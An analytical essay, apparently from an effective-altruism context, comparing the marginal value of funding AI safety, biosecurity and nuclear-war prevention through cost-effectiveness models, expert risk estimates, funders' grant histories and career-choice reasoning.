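The model allows for the possibility that a backup food supply would make nuclear war more likely. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate this effect from the response to the first predictions of nuclear winter. Those predictions raised the expected death toll from a nuclear war about tenfold, while the superpowers cut their arsenals by about 20% before the Cold War ended. Removing the least valuable fifth of the targets would reduce the damage by perhaps 10%. Because a very large change in expected harm had a small effect on arsenals, they infer that preparing food would lose only about 1% of its benefit by making war more likely. The survey version of the model uses 4%, to be cautious.

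### Objections from reviewers

Three of the paper's four authors had ties to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an organization that researches and promotes these foods and could gain funding from the result. Only eight of the 32 researchers surveyed replied. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four of the eight had ties to ALLFED. Denkenberger and colleagues disclose this and grant that it could have skewed the answers in favor of food.

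*The Unjournal*, a project that commissions public reviews of research, asked three specialists to evaluate the paper. They gave it overall scores of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100, according to evaluations compiled on the website Sciety. Anca Hanea, who studies how to combine expert judgments, gave it 80 but noted that nobody had tested whether a different model structure would change the result. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist and a friend of Sandberg's, gave it 65. He thought the ties to ALLFED were hard to avoid, since few outsiders would study the subject so closely.

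Alex Bates (2023), a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave the lowest score in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods"*. Bates thought the problem was important but that it would be premature to move money away from AI safety based on this paper. He found it absurd at first sight that about $86 million could prevent some 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The budget seemed to cover inventing the foods but not the raw materials or distribution, and the model seemed to assume that supply chains would survive. He also objected that Sandberg's version was in effect a survey of one person, and that the calculation did not discount future costs or benefits.

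Bates also questioned the value of the next dollar, arguing that if the foods are useless until someone finishes developing them, the first dollar achieves nothing by itself and the figure of 400 is meaningless. In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2023), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues answered that some of the early work is cheap and useful by itself, such as finding which foods could feed the most people. This is a fair reply for the first few million dollars. They agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They added that Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs before choosing his own, and that they wanted more money for food, not less for AI safety.

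If the programme cost ten times as much and did no more good, the advantage of its average dollar would fall from 20 times to 2 times in the survey version and disappear in Sandberg's version.

*Speedrun*, a quick evaluation of pilot projects for resilient foods, gives a separate and much less favorable estimate of about $260 million to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. In their reply, Denkenberger and colleagues give a median that works out to about $500,000 for the same gain in humanity's long-term potential. The *Speedrun* figure is "extremely rough", with a range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, and covers only pilots. But it falls near the middle of the 2022 paper's range for AI safety, so on that estimate resilient foods would have no clear advantage over AI safety.

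### The AI inputs since 2022

The paper's figures for AI safety are out of date. It estimated spending at about $10 million a year, whereas donors alone gave $566 million in 2025. It projected 500 researchers by the time dangerous systems arrived, but about 1,500 people were probably working on AI safety by late 2026. A more crowded field reduces the value of adding another researcher. A higher risk raises it, and Cotra and many others now put the risk from AI well above 5%.

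Denkenberger and colleagues found that for the next dollar to do more good in AI safety, three of their food inputs would have to be pessimistic in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. They did not vary the AI inputs in this test. The table varies them for the 100 millionth dollar, adding each change to the previous ones. Its figures are approximate because they treat the model as a simple product.

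| Change | Survey version: food relative to AI | Sandberg's version: food relative to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published result | 6 | 4 |
| 1,500 people in AI safety, not 500 | 18 | 12 |
| 25% risk from AI, not 5% | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Doubling AI safety work prevents 10% of the risk, not 3% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Food preparations matter for only ten years | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The growth of the field and the higher estimate of AI risk roughly cancel out. The answer also depends on Kwa's baseline for tractability and on whether advanced AI arrives within ten years and ends the nuclear danger one way or another. With the same changes, the next dollar for food would still be about 40 times as effective as the next dollar for AI in the survey version, and 2 or 3 times as effective in Sandberg's, if food work were as neglected as it was in 2022. So the model makes a much stronger case for spending a few million dollars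 on emergency food than for spending a hundred million.

### Sixty million to one

Grilo, a contractor for ALLFED, reached the opposite conclusion about nuclear war in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grilo began with three estimates:

- a 1.31% chance each year that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war, based on a Metaculus forecast
- a 4.22% chance that the world could then not produce enough food for everyone
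- a one-in-a-million chance that humanity would die out if it could not

Their product is about 1 in 2 billion a year. Grilo then averaged it with a far lower figure, based on the death tolls of past wars, to get about 6 in a trillion. For AI, he guessed a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction each year, which is 1.7 million times that figure. He estimated that nuclear risk received 35 times as much money as AI risk. Multiplying 1.7 million by 35 gives the ratio of about 60 million.

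The most important input is the one-in-a-million chance of extinction. It comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, so it is roughly the chance that a species dies out in an ordinary year, not in one when the world cannot feed everyone. Grilo defends the figure by arguing that food would be shared unequally, so some people would still have enough, and that countries such as Australia could produce more than they needed. Luke Oman, who has modeled nuclear winter, has guessed that the chance of extinction is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, though for a more severe winter than the one in Grilo's threshold.

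Using a chance of 1 in 1,000 and setting aside the estimate from past wars would lower the ratio from 60 million to about 640. Using Ord's estimates of the two risks with Grilo's spending figures would give a ratio of about 3,500. AI would still rank first in both cases, but a good enough nuclear project could conceivably make up a factor of 640. Updating the spending figures matters much less. Nuclear work received about four times as much as AI safety in 2025, rather than 35 times, which would lower Grilo's ratio to about 7 million.

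Grilo does not believe that the best AI grants are 60 million times as good as the best nuclear ones, because nuclear work has indirect benefits. One commenter argued that these benefits matter most. A war between Russia and NATO could wreck Western economies and the supply of computer chips, leaving China to control the development of advanced AI. The commenter thought this could greatly raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship, even without a nuclear winter. Grilo had answered a similar point in the post, suggesting that people who care about who controls AI can do more by working on AI directly.

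This is the main difference from the food model. Sandberg's figure of a 7% loss includes a collapse from which civilization never recovers and worse values being built into later AI systems, while Grilo's figure of one in a million counts only extinction. Sandberg's figure is 70,000 times as large, and neither has much evidence behind it.

### How much a country should spend

The economist Charles Jones asked how much a society should spend on AI risk in total, rather than where the next dollar should go. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of people. In his model, a person can either consume income today or use some of it to lower the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. The best choice is to keep spending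 on safety until another dollar of consumption would be worth just as much. This gives:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, so it is close to what the importance–tractability–neglectedness formula calls tractability. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years divided by a year's consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so the ratio is around 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is:

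0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

A society should then spend about 1.8% of its income on reducing AI risk, even if it places no value on future generations. One per cent of American output is about $290 billion, over a hundred times the highest estimate of worldwide AI safety funding in 2026.

Jones's full model gives a much higher answer, 15.8% of output every year for ten years. It assumes that the risk is 1% without any spending, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The answer is higher mainly because effectiveness works out at 0.275, not the cautious 0.01. Nobody has measured how much spending can reduce AI risk, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations.

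Spending nothing is best when the following product is below 1:

share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate × years until the danger × willingness to pay

Willingness to pay is the fraction of a year's output that people would give up to eliminate all the removable risk. In the main case it is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and even the first dollar would not be worth spending.

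Jones writes that the same approach could apply to other existential risks. Applying it to pandemics or nuclear war would require estimates of the chance that the danger kills a given person, how much of that chance money could remove, how quickly spending would remove it, and how long the danger will last. The table changes only the chance of death and keeps Jones's other assumptions. Ord's estimates cover a century, so the table uses a tenth of each. It also treats every existential catastrophe as killing everyone.

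| Danger | Chance of death over ten years | Product (spend nothing if below 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, from Ord's 10% | 1% | 3 |
| Engineered pathogens, from Ord's 3.3% | 0.33% | About 1 |
| Nuclear war, from Ord's 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.03 |
| US–Russia war at 0.6% a year, if it killed half of Americans | About 3% | About 9 |

The two nuclear rows imply opposite spending priorities. Ord's figure counts only wars that end humanity's prospects, but Jones's equation is based on the value of the lives of people alive today, who could also be killed in a war that humanity survived. If money could reduce both risks equally well, which is doubtful, Americans who care only about their own lives might therefore want to spend more on preventing nuclear war than on reducing AI risk.

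A high recommended total also doesn't mean that the next dollar is especially valuable. When Jones made safety spending more effective, so that spending a year's output would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best share fell from 15.8% to 12.5% because less money was needed. If Snyder-Beattie is right that about $1 billion could halve the worst biological risks, the first billion would be very well spent, even though nobody should spend 5% of national output on them.

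### Extinction from engineered pathogens

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Millett and Snyder-Beattie compared preventing human extinction with ordinary biosecurity. They estimated the chance of extinction in three ways.

The first was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median answer was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. The second began with a US study of research on dangerous viruses, adjusted to give a 0.016% to 0.8% yearly chance of a pandemic from such research worldwide. It then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure described in the paper as "somewhat arbitrary". The result is a yearly risk of existential catastrophe between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million.

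The third method extrapolated from past attacks and wars, in which events that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. If this pattern holds for the largest attacks, about 1 biological attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of such disasters lead to extinction, the extinction risk from terrorism is 1.4 in a million a year. A similar calculation for war gives 0.5 in a million.

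Over a century, the third method gives a total risk of about 0.02%, close to the tournament superforecasters' 0.01% and a hundredth of the survey's 2%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that methods based on the past leave out the main reason for concern, which is that biotechnology is making weapons easier to build. But no attack has killed nearly enough people to show that the pattern extends to billions of deaths.

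"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" concludes that preventing extinction can be more cost-effective than preventing smaller attacks, even on the lower estimates, if we count future generations. This supports working on the worst biological cases instead of ordinary ones, but it doesn't show that biological risk should get funding before AI risk.

The paper also put the cost of reducing extinction risk far higher than Snyder-Beattie does now. It assumed that $250 billion would reduce the risk by 1%, whereas his current plan would spend $1 billion to halve it, which makes each dollar 12,500 times as effective. The 2017 figure was a deliberately cautious estimate for general improvements in public health, and the new plan is more targeted. Even so, the two differ by more than Kwa's whole range for tractability.

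### The break-even point

The formula for ranking problems gives a simple test of whether biology should get the next dollar. Biology wins if:

biology spending ÷ AI spending < (biological risk × its tractability) ÷ (AI risk × its tractability)

At the midpoints of Cotra's estimates, the risk is 25% from AI and 2% from biology. If the two fields are equally tractable, extra money reduces more risk in biology when biology's relevant spending is below 8% of AI's. If biology is three times as tractable, that threshold rises to 24%.

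Donors gave $566 million to AI safety in 2025. AI therefore ranks above biology if donors gave more than $45 million to biosecurity, assuming the fields are equally tractable, or more than $136 million, assuming biology is three times as tractable. Coefficient Giving alone committed $65 million to biosecurity that year, so AI ranks narrowly higher in the first case, and biology ranks higher in the second unless other donors gave more than $71 million. Counting government spending raises the thresholds only slightly, to $54 million and $161 million, but raises biology spending to $6.8 billion, which puts AI far ahead in both cases.

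Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at 0.1% and the risk from AI at 10%, so if the two were equally tractable, nuclear work would rank above AI work only if it received less than 1% as much money. Counting only donors, that threshold was $5.7 million in 2025, while donors gave nuclear security between $27 million and $47 million in recent years. If nuclear work were three times as tractable as AI work, the threshold would be $17 million, which is still less than donors gave. With government spending included, the two thresholds are $6.7 million and $20 million, while actual spending on nuclear work is about $2.7 billion.

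The next table shows how many times as tractable as AI safety each field must be for its next dollar to do as much good. A figure below 1 means the field's next dollar does more good than AI safety's even if the field is somewhat less tractable. The 2026 columns use the $1.85 billion that AI donors expected to give and the $150 million that Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity by September. They leave nuclear donations and government spending unchanged.

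| Field and source of the risk estimates | Donors only, 2025 | With governments, 2025 | Donors only, 2026 | With governments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Cotra | 1.4 | 127 | 1.0 | 44 |
| Biology, Ord | 0.3 | 31 | 0.2 | 11 |
| Biology, superforecasters (extinction) | 4.4 | 386 | 3.1 | 133 |
| Nuclear, Ord | 5–8 | 403 | 1.5–2.5 | 138 |
| Nuclear, superforecasters (extinction) | 0.2–0.4 | 21 | 0.1 | 7 |
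| Nuclear, superforecasters (over 10% of humanity dies) | Under 0.1 | 2.1 | Under 0.1 | 0.7 |

For biology, the definition of spending matters most. Including governments raises the required tractability almost ninetyfold in 2025, while switching from Ord's risk estimates to the superforecasters' raises it about twelvefold. For nuclear war, the risk estimate matters even more than the definition of spending. With governments included, the required tractability in 2025 is 403 on Ord's figures for existential catastrophe and about 2 on the superforecasters' figures for a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. With AI's expected funding for 2026, nuclear war ranks above AI on the superforecasters' figures, even with government spending included.

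Cotra's estimates put biology almost exactly at the break-even point in 2026 if one counts only donors. Tripling biology's tractability would put it clearly ahead on that measure, but would not change the result if one also counts governments.

But tractability also depends on which spending is counted, so a change to the spending figure requires a new tractability estimate. Suppose that $1 billion really would halve biological risk. Adding it to the $150 million from Coefficient Giving would double spending nearly three times, so each doubling would remove about 17% of the risk. That is 1.7 times Kwa's baseline, and biology needs only 1.0 times the baseline to match an AI field at the baseline, so biology comes out ahead. Adding the same $1 billion to government and donor money combined would be only a fifth of a doubling, which makes biology look about 25 times as tractable as the baseline.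 But biology would then need 44 times the baseline to match AI, so AI comes out ahead.

The plan is the same in both cases, but the answers differ because, with logarithmic returns, the first dollars of the billion are far more valuable than the last when the field starts out small.

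## How funders have divided their money

Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder of both AI safety and biosecurity, has been publishing its reasons for choosing between catastrophic risks since 2014. It initially ranked biosecurity first, but now spends more than five times as much on AI as on biosecurity. It has never made nuclear policy a priority, and two smaller funders took up nuclear work partly because so few others would fund it.

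### From biosecurity to AI

Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote its first ranking of catastrophic risks when it was still a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014) put biosecurity first, research on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) second, and AI third, with doubts. He thought nuclear weapons could do as much harm as any of these, but foundations already gave nuclear security tens of millions of dollars a year. He knew of no other catastrophic risk, except climate change, that got even $10 million.

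This ranking depended on counting donors separately from governments. The US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, so including that money would have made biosecurity look crowded too. Berger thought the distinction mattered because foundations have different incentives from governments and might influence how governments spend much larger sums.

On AI, he was inclined to defer to most researchers, who did not seem to expect much danger from powerful autonomous systems. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, disagreed in a note on the same post. He accepted that there might be little useful work to do yet, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify trying even with a low chance of success.

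A year later the project, by then called Open Philanthropy, still ranked biosecurity first. It considered this the most threatening risk on its list, with the possible exception of AI, and the one that most needed a full-time specialist (Open Philanthropy, 2015). The organization had become more interested in AI after many experts at a conference endorsed research on its risks. But Elon Musk had just promised $10 million for that research, and Open Philanthropy did not know what would be left to fund.

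Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) used the three factors of the formula to argue for making AI a major priority. For importance, he gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, and thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh the 90% chance that it would not. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall. For neglectedness, he pointed out that only a few organizations worked on the risks, that they had few links to mainstream AI researchers, and that Musk was turning his attention to OpenAI.

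His main doubt had long been whether AI risk was tractable. He used to think AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that early safety research would be useless. He changed his mind partly because he now took seriously the possibility that it could arrive within 20 years, and partly because researchers had shown him problems they could already work on, such as how to stop an AI system from tampering with its reward signal. Even if this research produced nothing useful, paying for it would bring people into the field.

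Few projects were ready to fund, so Karnofsky mainly proposed spending senior staff's time, which he considered scarcer than money. Berger took longer to persuade. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, he writes that he at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that people who expected rapid progress have since made better predictions than he has.

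Coefficient Giving granted 5.6 times as much for AI as for biosecurity in 2024 ($168 million and $30 million) and 5.4 times as much in 2025 ($351 million and $65 million). If the fields are equally tractable, the budget-splitting rule would give AI three times as much as biology on Ord's estimates and 12.5 times as much at the midpoints of Cotra's. Coefficient Giving's split falls between these two ratios, although the rule applies to everyone's combined spending.

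Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, about 40% of it to AI and biosecurity combined. The largest share of its main donors' giving so far has gone to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

### Who funds nuclear work instead

Coefficient Giving's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a brief review from 2015, put foundations' nuclear grants at about $30 million a year. It identified gaps in advocacy inside the United States and in policy work outside it. The second gap was larger but harder for an American donor to fill. The review questioned funding more work on arms reduction, because the American and Russian arsenals were already shrinking and experts saw few openings for donors. The arsenals have since shrunk from about 15,300 warheads to about 10,500, but the last treaty that limited them has expired.

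When the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear security, Open Philanthropy did not replace it. Todd (2024) explains in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* that Open Philanthropy had raised its standard for grants and was concentrating on AI safety and biosecurity. Its grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative was for biosecurity.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, responded to MacArthur's exit. It started a nuclear programme in December 2021 and planned to grant up to $10 million initially, according to *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*. Longview hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie Corporation for more than a decade, to lead the programme. Open Philanthropy contributed $500,000 over two years, according to its *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*.

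Longview's nuclear programme was supposed to get most of its money from the Future Fund, a foundation financed by FTX. After FTX collapsed, the programme had only about $500,000 to give away in 2023. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, suggested that a group of smaller donors provide at least $3 million a year. He was not sure this would do more good than AI safety or biosecurity grants, so he did not think Open Philanthropy was obviously wrong to stay out of nuclear funding. He expected nuclear grants to appeal most to donors who worry about catastrophes but are sceptical about AI safety.

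Founders Pledge also argued for nuclear grants based on the cost of saving a life. Its researcher Christian Ruhl estimated that doubling donors' spending on nuclear risk, which he put at $32.1 million in 2021, would save a life for every $1,550. Vasco Grilo cited the estimate in the discussion of Todd's post and noted that this was about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. The argument could persuade someone who gives no extra weight to human extinction, but it depends on a guess about how much the extra money would reduce the risk of war.

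Both organizations also give through the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Carnegie Corporation of New York's list of the consortium's first twelve grants names Longview as a supporter of ten. Founders Pledge supported one, a $440,000 project on crisis channels and arms control, which fits its interest in limiting a war after it starts. Nuclear work is still probably a small part of Longview's giving. Even if Longview provided all of the roughly $5 million the consortium has to distribute each year, that would be about a tenth of the $50 million or more that *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports for 2025.

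### Organizations that concentrate on AI

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, gave $35 million to AI safety in 2025 and recommended $64 million in 2026. *Open Thread 428*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the fund's recent rounds as focused on making AI go well, through technical safety, policy, and protecting freedom and fairness. The fund's stated purpose is humanity's long-term survival and flourishing, which could also include preventing pandemics or nuclear war. In 2026 it added separate tracks for animal welfare, climate change and human self-enhancement. Tallinn's own priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

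The fund uses a method similar to the formula, but applies it to projects instead of whole fields. Several advisers each estimate how the value of another dollar to an applicant would fall as the applicant receives more. Software then uses these estimates to distribute the money.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice rather than grants, made a similar choice in March 2025. It announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to human-level AI go well, and would keep its existing material on other problems online. Its two main reasons were that AI companies could plausibly build human-level AI by 2030 and that little had been done to reduce the risks.

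### Why portfolios differ from the formula

Coefficient Giving spreads its money across worldviews, meaning different sets of assumptions about whose welfare counts and what evidence to trust. Someone who followed the formula strictly would instead give each dollar to whichever problem had the highest marginal value. Suppose a donor is equally unsure of two worldviews. Under the first, which counts future generations, a dollar for AI safety does 1,000 units of good and a dollar for malaria nets does 1. Under the second, which counts only people alive now, the AI dollar does 1 unit and the nets dollar does 10. Averaging gives about 500 for AI and 5.5 for nets, so AI would get everything until its returns fell about ninetyfold. A donor who spreads money across worldviews might instead give each worldview half the budget. One reason to do this is that nobody knows whether a unit of good means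 the same thing in both.

The choice of worldview can matter more than the choice among AI, biological and nuclear risk. In the discussion of Todd's post, Grilo estimated that campaigns for better treatment of chickens do 446 times as much good per dollar as doubling donors' nuclear spending, and someone who accepted that figure would give nothing to nuclear work.

Coefficient Giving tries to equalize marginal returns within each cause and sometimes across causes, but Berger acknowledges in his letter that the worldviews still compete for a fixed budget. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving's board set aside money for GiveWell's recommendations in the coming year.

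Funders also have limited staff time. Coefficient Giving has roughly 70 people working on AI safety grants, so a budget of $1 billion comes to about $14 million per person. Todd's proposed nuclear fund of $3 million, with two grantmakers, would come to $1.5 million per person. If staff time were the only limit, a dollar granted to nuclear work would have to do more than nine times as much good as a dollar granted to AI safety to justify the same staff time. A large foundation can therefore reasonably pass over a small field that would suit a smaller donor.

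Coefficient Giving has tried to get more from its staff by simplifying approvals. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, the founder of an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety, it agreed to give $10 million towards the institute. But funders also need organizations that can use the money. Berger writes that many of his best grants were possible only after his staff had recruited a founder or in effect set up the organization themselves. This takes far more work per dollar at first, though it can greatly increase how much money a field can absorb later.

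Small grants can do the same. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were running as a side project. The programme had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It became MATS, which now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. MATS is one of the successes, and many small grants must have led to nothing so large.

Expertise also keeps funders in the fields they know. Robichaud knows which of the projects MacArthur abandoned were good. His years at Carnegie Corporation would be much less useful for judging AI research, so Longview could not improve its results simply by moving him to whichever field ranked highest.

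Donors also have to consider how other donors will react. If Coefficient Giving would cover a group's whole $1 million budget, and someone else gives the group $200,000, Coefficient may give $800,000 and spend the other $200,000 elsewhere. The other donor has then in effect funded Coefficient's next-best grant. In nuclear security, other donors are unlikely to cover a group's shortfall, so a donation probably raises the group's budget by close to the full amount. Small donors therefore have a reason to look outside the largest funder's priorities, as long as the projects there are not much worse.

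### Choosing a career

Personal fit matters more for careers than for donations because a dollar is equally useful whoever gives it, whereas two people may do very different amounts of good in the same job. A person should choose the smaller cause if their advantage in it, over what they could do in the larger one, exceeds the difference between the causes. Cotra's estimates roughly imply that AI and biology break even when only donors' money counts, and in that case even a slight advantage in one should decide a person's choice.

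If government money is also counted, additional funding in 2026 is 44 times as valuable in AI as in biology. If the same ratio held for careers, biology would be the better choice only for someone more than 44 times as productive there as in AI. An experienced virologist might be, especially if no AI safety group would hire them, but a student who could train for either field almost certainly would not be.

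*Longtermists Should Work on AI* argues that AI safety and governance need so many kinds of skills that few people are better suited to another field, and that even most biologists should switch. The most popular reply was that someone very well suited to nuclear work might still reduce existential risk more by doing it. That is true for some people, but only those with unusual skills or access that a newcomer would not have.

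A person who takes a job also adds only the difference between their work and the work of whoever would otherwise have been hired. Suppose Anna could do 10 units of good in an AI job or 8 in a biosecurity job, and Ben could do 6 in the AI job or 1 in the biosecurity job. Anna is better at both jobs, but together they achieve 14 units if she takes the biosecurity job and Ben takes the AI job, and only 11 if they swap.

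In 2024 Todd spoke to more than 25 people, mostly senior managers and researchers, about gaps in work on catastrophic risk. Todd's *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* reports that neglected causes and skills had become harder to find, so motivation had become more important in choosing what to do. The formula predicts this, because as money and people move to where they are most useful, fields differ less, so differences between individuals matter more. Todd also heard that AI safety was attracting many junior people and probably lacked mentors and managers, so an experienced manager might add more than another promising graduate.

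He thinks people choosing a career should compare broad fields as well as particular projects, because the best project will probably have changed by the time they have spent five years building expertise. That favors transferable skills. Someone who learns to run a laboratory supply chain, for example, could work on respirators now and vaccines later, whereas expertise in one arms control treaty may lose much of its value when the treaty expires.

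80,000 Hours turned towards AI seven months before Cotra advised generalists to consider leaving AI for biosecurity. Both could be right about different people. A particular reader can't learn from either piece of advice which job they would get or how good they would be at it, and applying for jobs in both fields is an easy way to find out.

### Whether too few people decide

Open Philanthropy designed its process to put major weight on the views of its leaders and program officers, as Karnofsky (2016) explains in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*. At its successor, a grant now usually needs approval from only one person besides its investigator. A mistaken assumption shared by a few people could therefore affect hundreds of millions of dollars.

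Other funders do not always provide an independent check. Open Philanthropy helped pay for Longview's nuclear grantmaking, and its biosecurity specialist, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, reviewed Founders Pledge's donor guide to biological risks. His review probably improved the guide, but agreement between Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

Karnofsky himself raised the danger of an "echo chamber" in 2016. His team asked to talk to 35 AI researchers, looking especially for sceptics, and spoke to 25. Most seemed generally supportive, though few had thought much about the risks, and a few prominent and possibly very sceptical researchers declined to talk. The interviews were a sensible precaution but probably made support look broader than it was.

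Todd suggested that a new foundation with $1 billion could be worth several times as much as giving the same money to Open Philanthropy. He supposed that effective altruist donors had about $20 billion to allocate. If an independent funder's ideas improved their decisions by 10%, that would be worth $2 billion. A second large funder might also find good grants that Open Philanthropy had missed and make the field more attractive to people who do not want their careers to depend on one organization.

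A reader replied that the new foundation would spend much less than $1 billion a year and would need its own staff. The reader added that Open Philanthropy would change its grants in response, so the new foundation would pay for some projects that Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway. Todd agreed with the last point but thought the idea would work if just one of his three benefits was real. His 10% figure is a guess, and a new funder who hired the same advisers might bring few new ideas.

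Coefficient Giving has since attracted more donors, who provided over $200 million in 2025. This makes it less dependent on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but adds little independent judgment because the same staff advise all the donors. The Hewlett Foundation (2026), which once ran a nuclear security initiative, is a more independent source of judgment. It has announced $100 million over five years for security risks from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, including attacks on power grids and hospitals. But $20 million a year is far too little to balance Coefficient Giving.

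Many donors also depend on the success of AI companies. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the companies is coming to depend on their valuations. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes they did so partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. The transfer keeps them from profiting personally, but it would not replace the money other donors would lose if AI stocks crashed.

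### Whether funders create the neglect they measure

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) said in its plans for 2019 that it focused most on AI, partly because funders were interested and partly because it saw good opportunities to contribute. It also studied nuclear war. When funders prefer one subject, researchers move to it, and the subjects they leave can then look neglected or short of people worth funding.

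The same problem affects judgments about how much money a field can use. Karnofsky found few AI projects ready to fund in 2016 but decided to spend staff time creating opportunities. If Open Philanthropy had done the same in nuclear policy, that field might now be able to use much more money.

When a reader of Todd's *Updates* asked why Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was not doing more for nuclear security, Todd answered that time spent on small grants there could go to larger grants elsewhere, and that AI safety and the worst biological risks were probably still more pressing. The reader then suggested that Open Philanthropy expand its capacity if nobody else would fund the work. Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people in 2026, so its capacity is partly its own choice. But in a recruitment notice that year, it accepted responsibility only for catastrophes from transformative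 AI or biotechnology that more funding could have prevented. It may still have good reasons for leaving out nuclear war, especially if its leaders accept estimates like Ord's.

Critics can also suspect that funders choose a cause first and justify it afterwards. Berger and Karnofsky used the same three criteria in 2014 and disagreed about AI, so the criteria did not settle the question. Berger set nuclear security aside because he considered it crowded, at a time when donors gave it tens of millions of dollars a year. AI safety now gets many times that amount, and Coefficient Giving is increasing its AI grants faster than ever.

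The funders have a reasonable defense. Karnofsky published his disagreement with Berger two years before AI became a priority, listed his doubts when it did, and promised to review the decision after about a year. Coefficient Giving now thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and Berger writes that by early 2025 more capable models had made safety experiments easier, leaving money and talent as the main limits. Higher importance and tractability could justify giving more to a field that is less neglected. Outsiders could test this defense more easily if funders said in advance how crowded AI safety would have to become, or how far their estimates of the risk would have to fall, before they moved money to another field.
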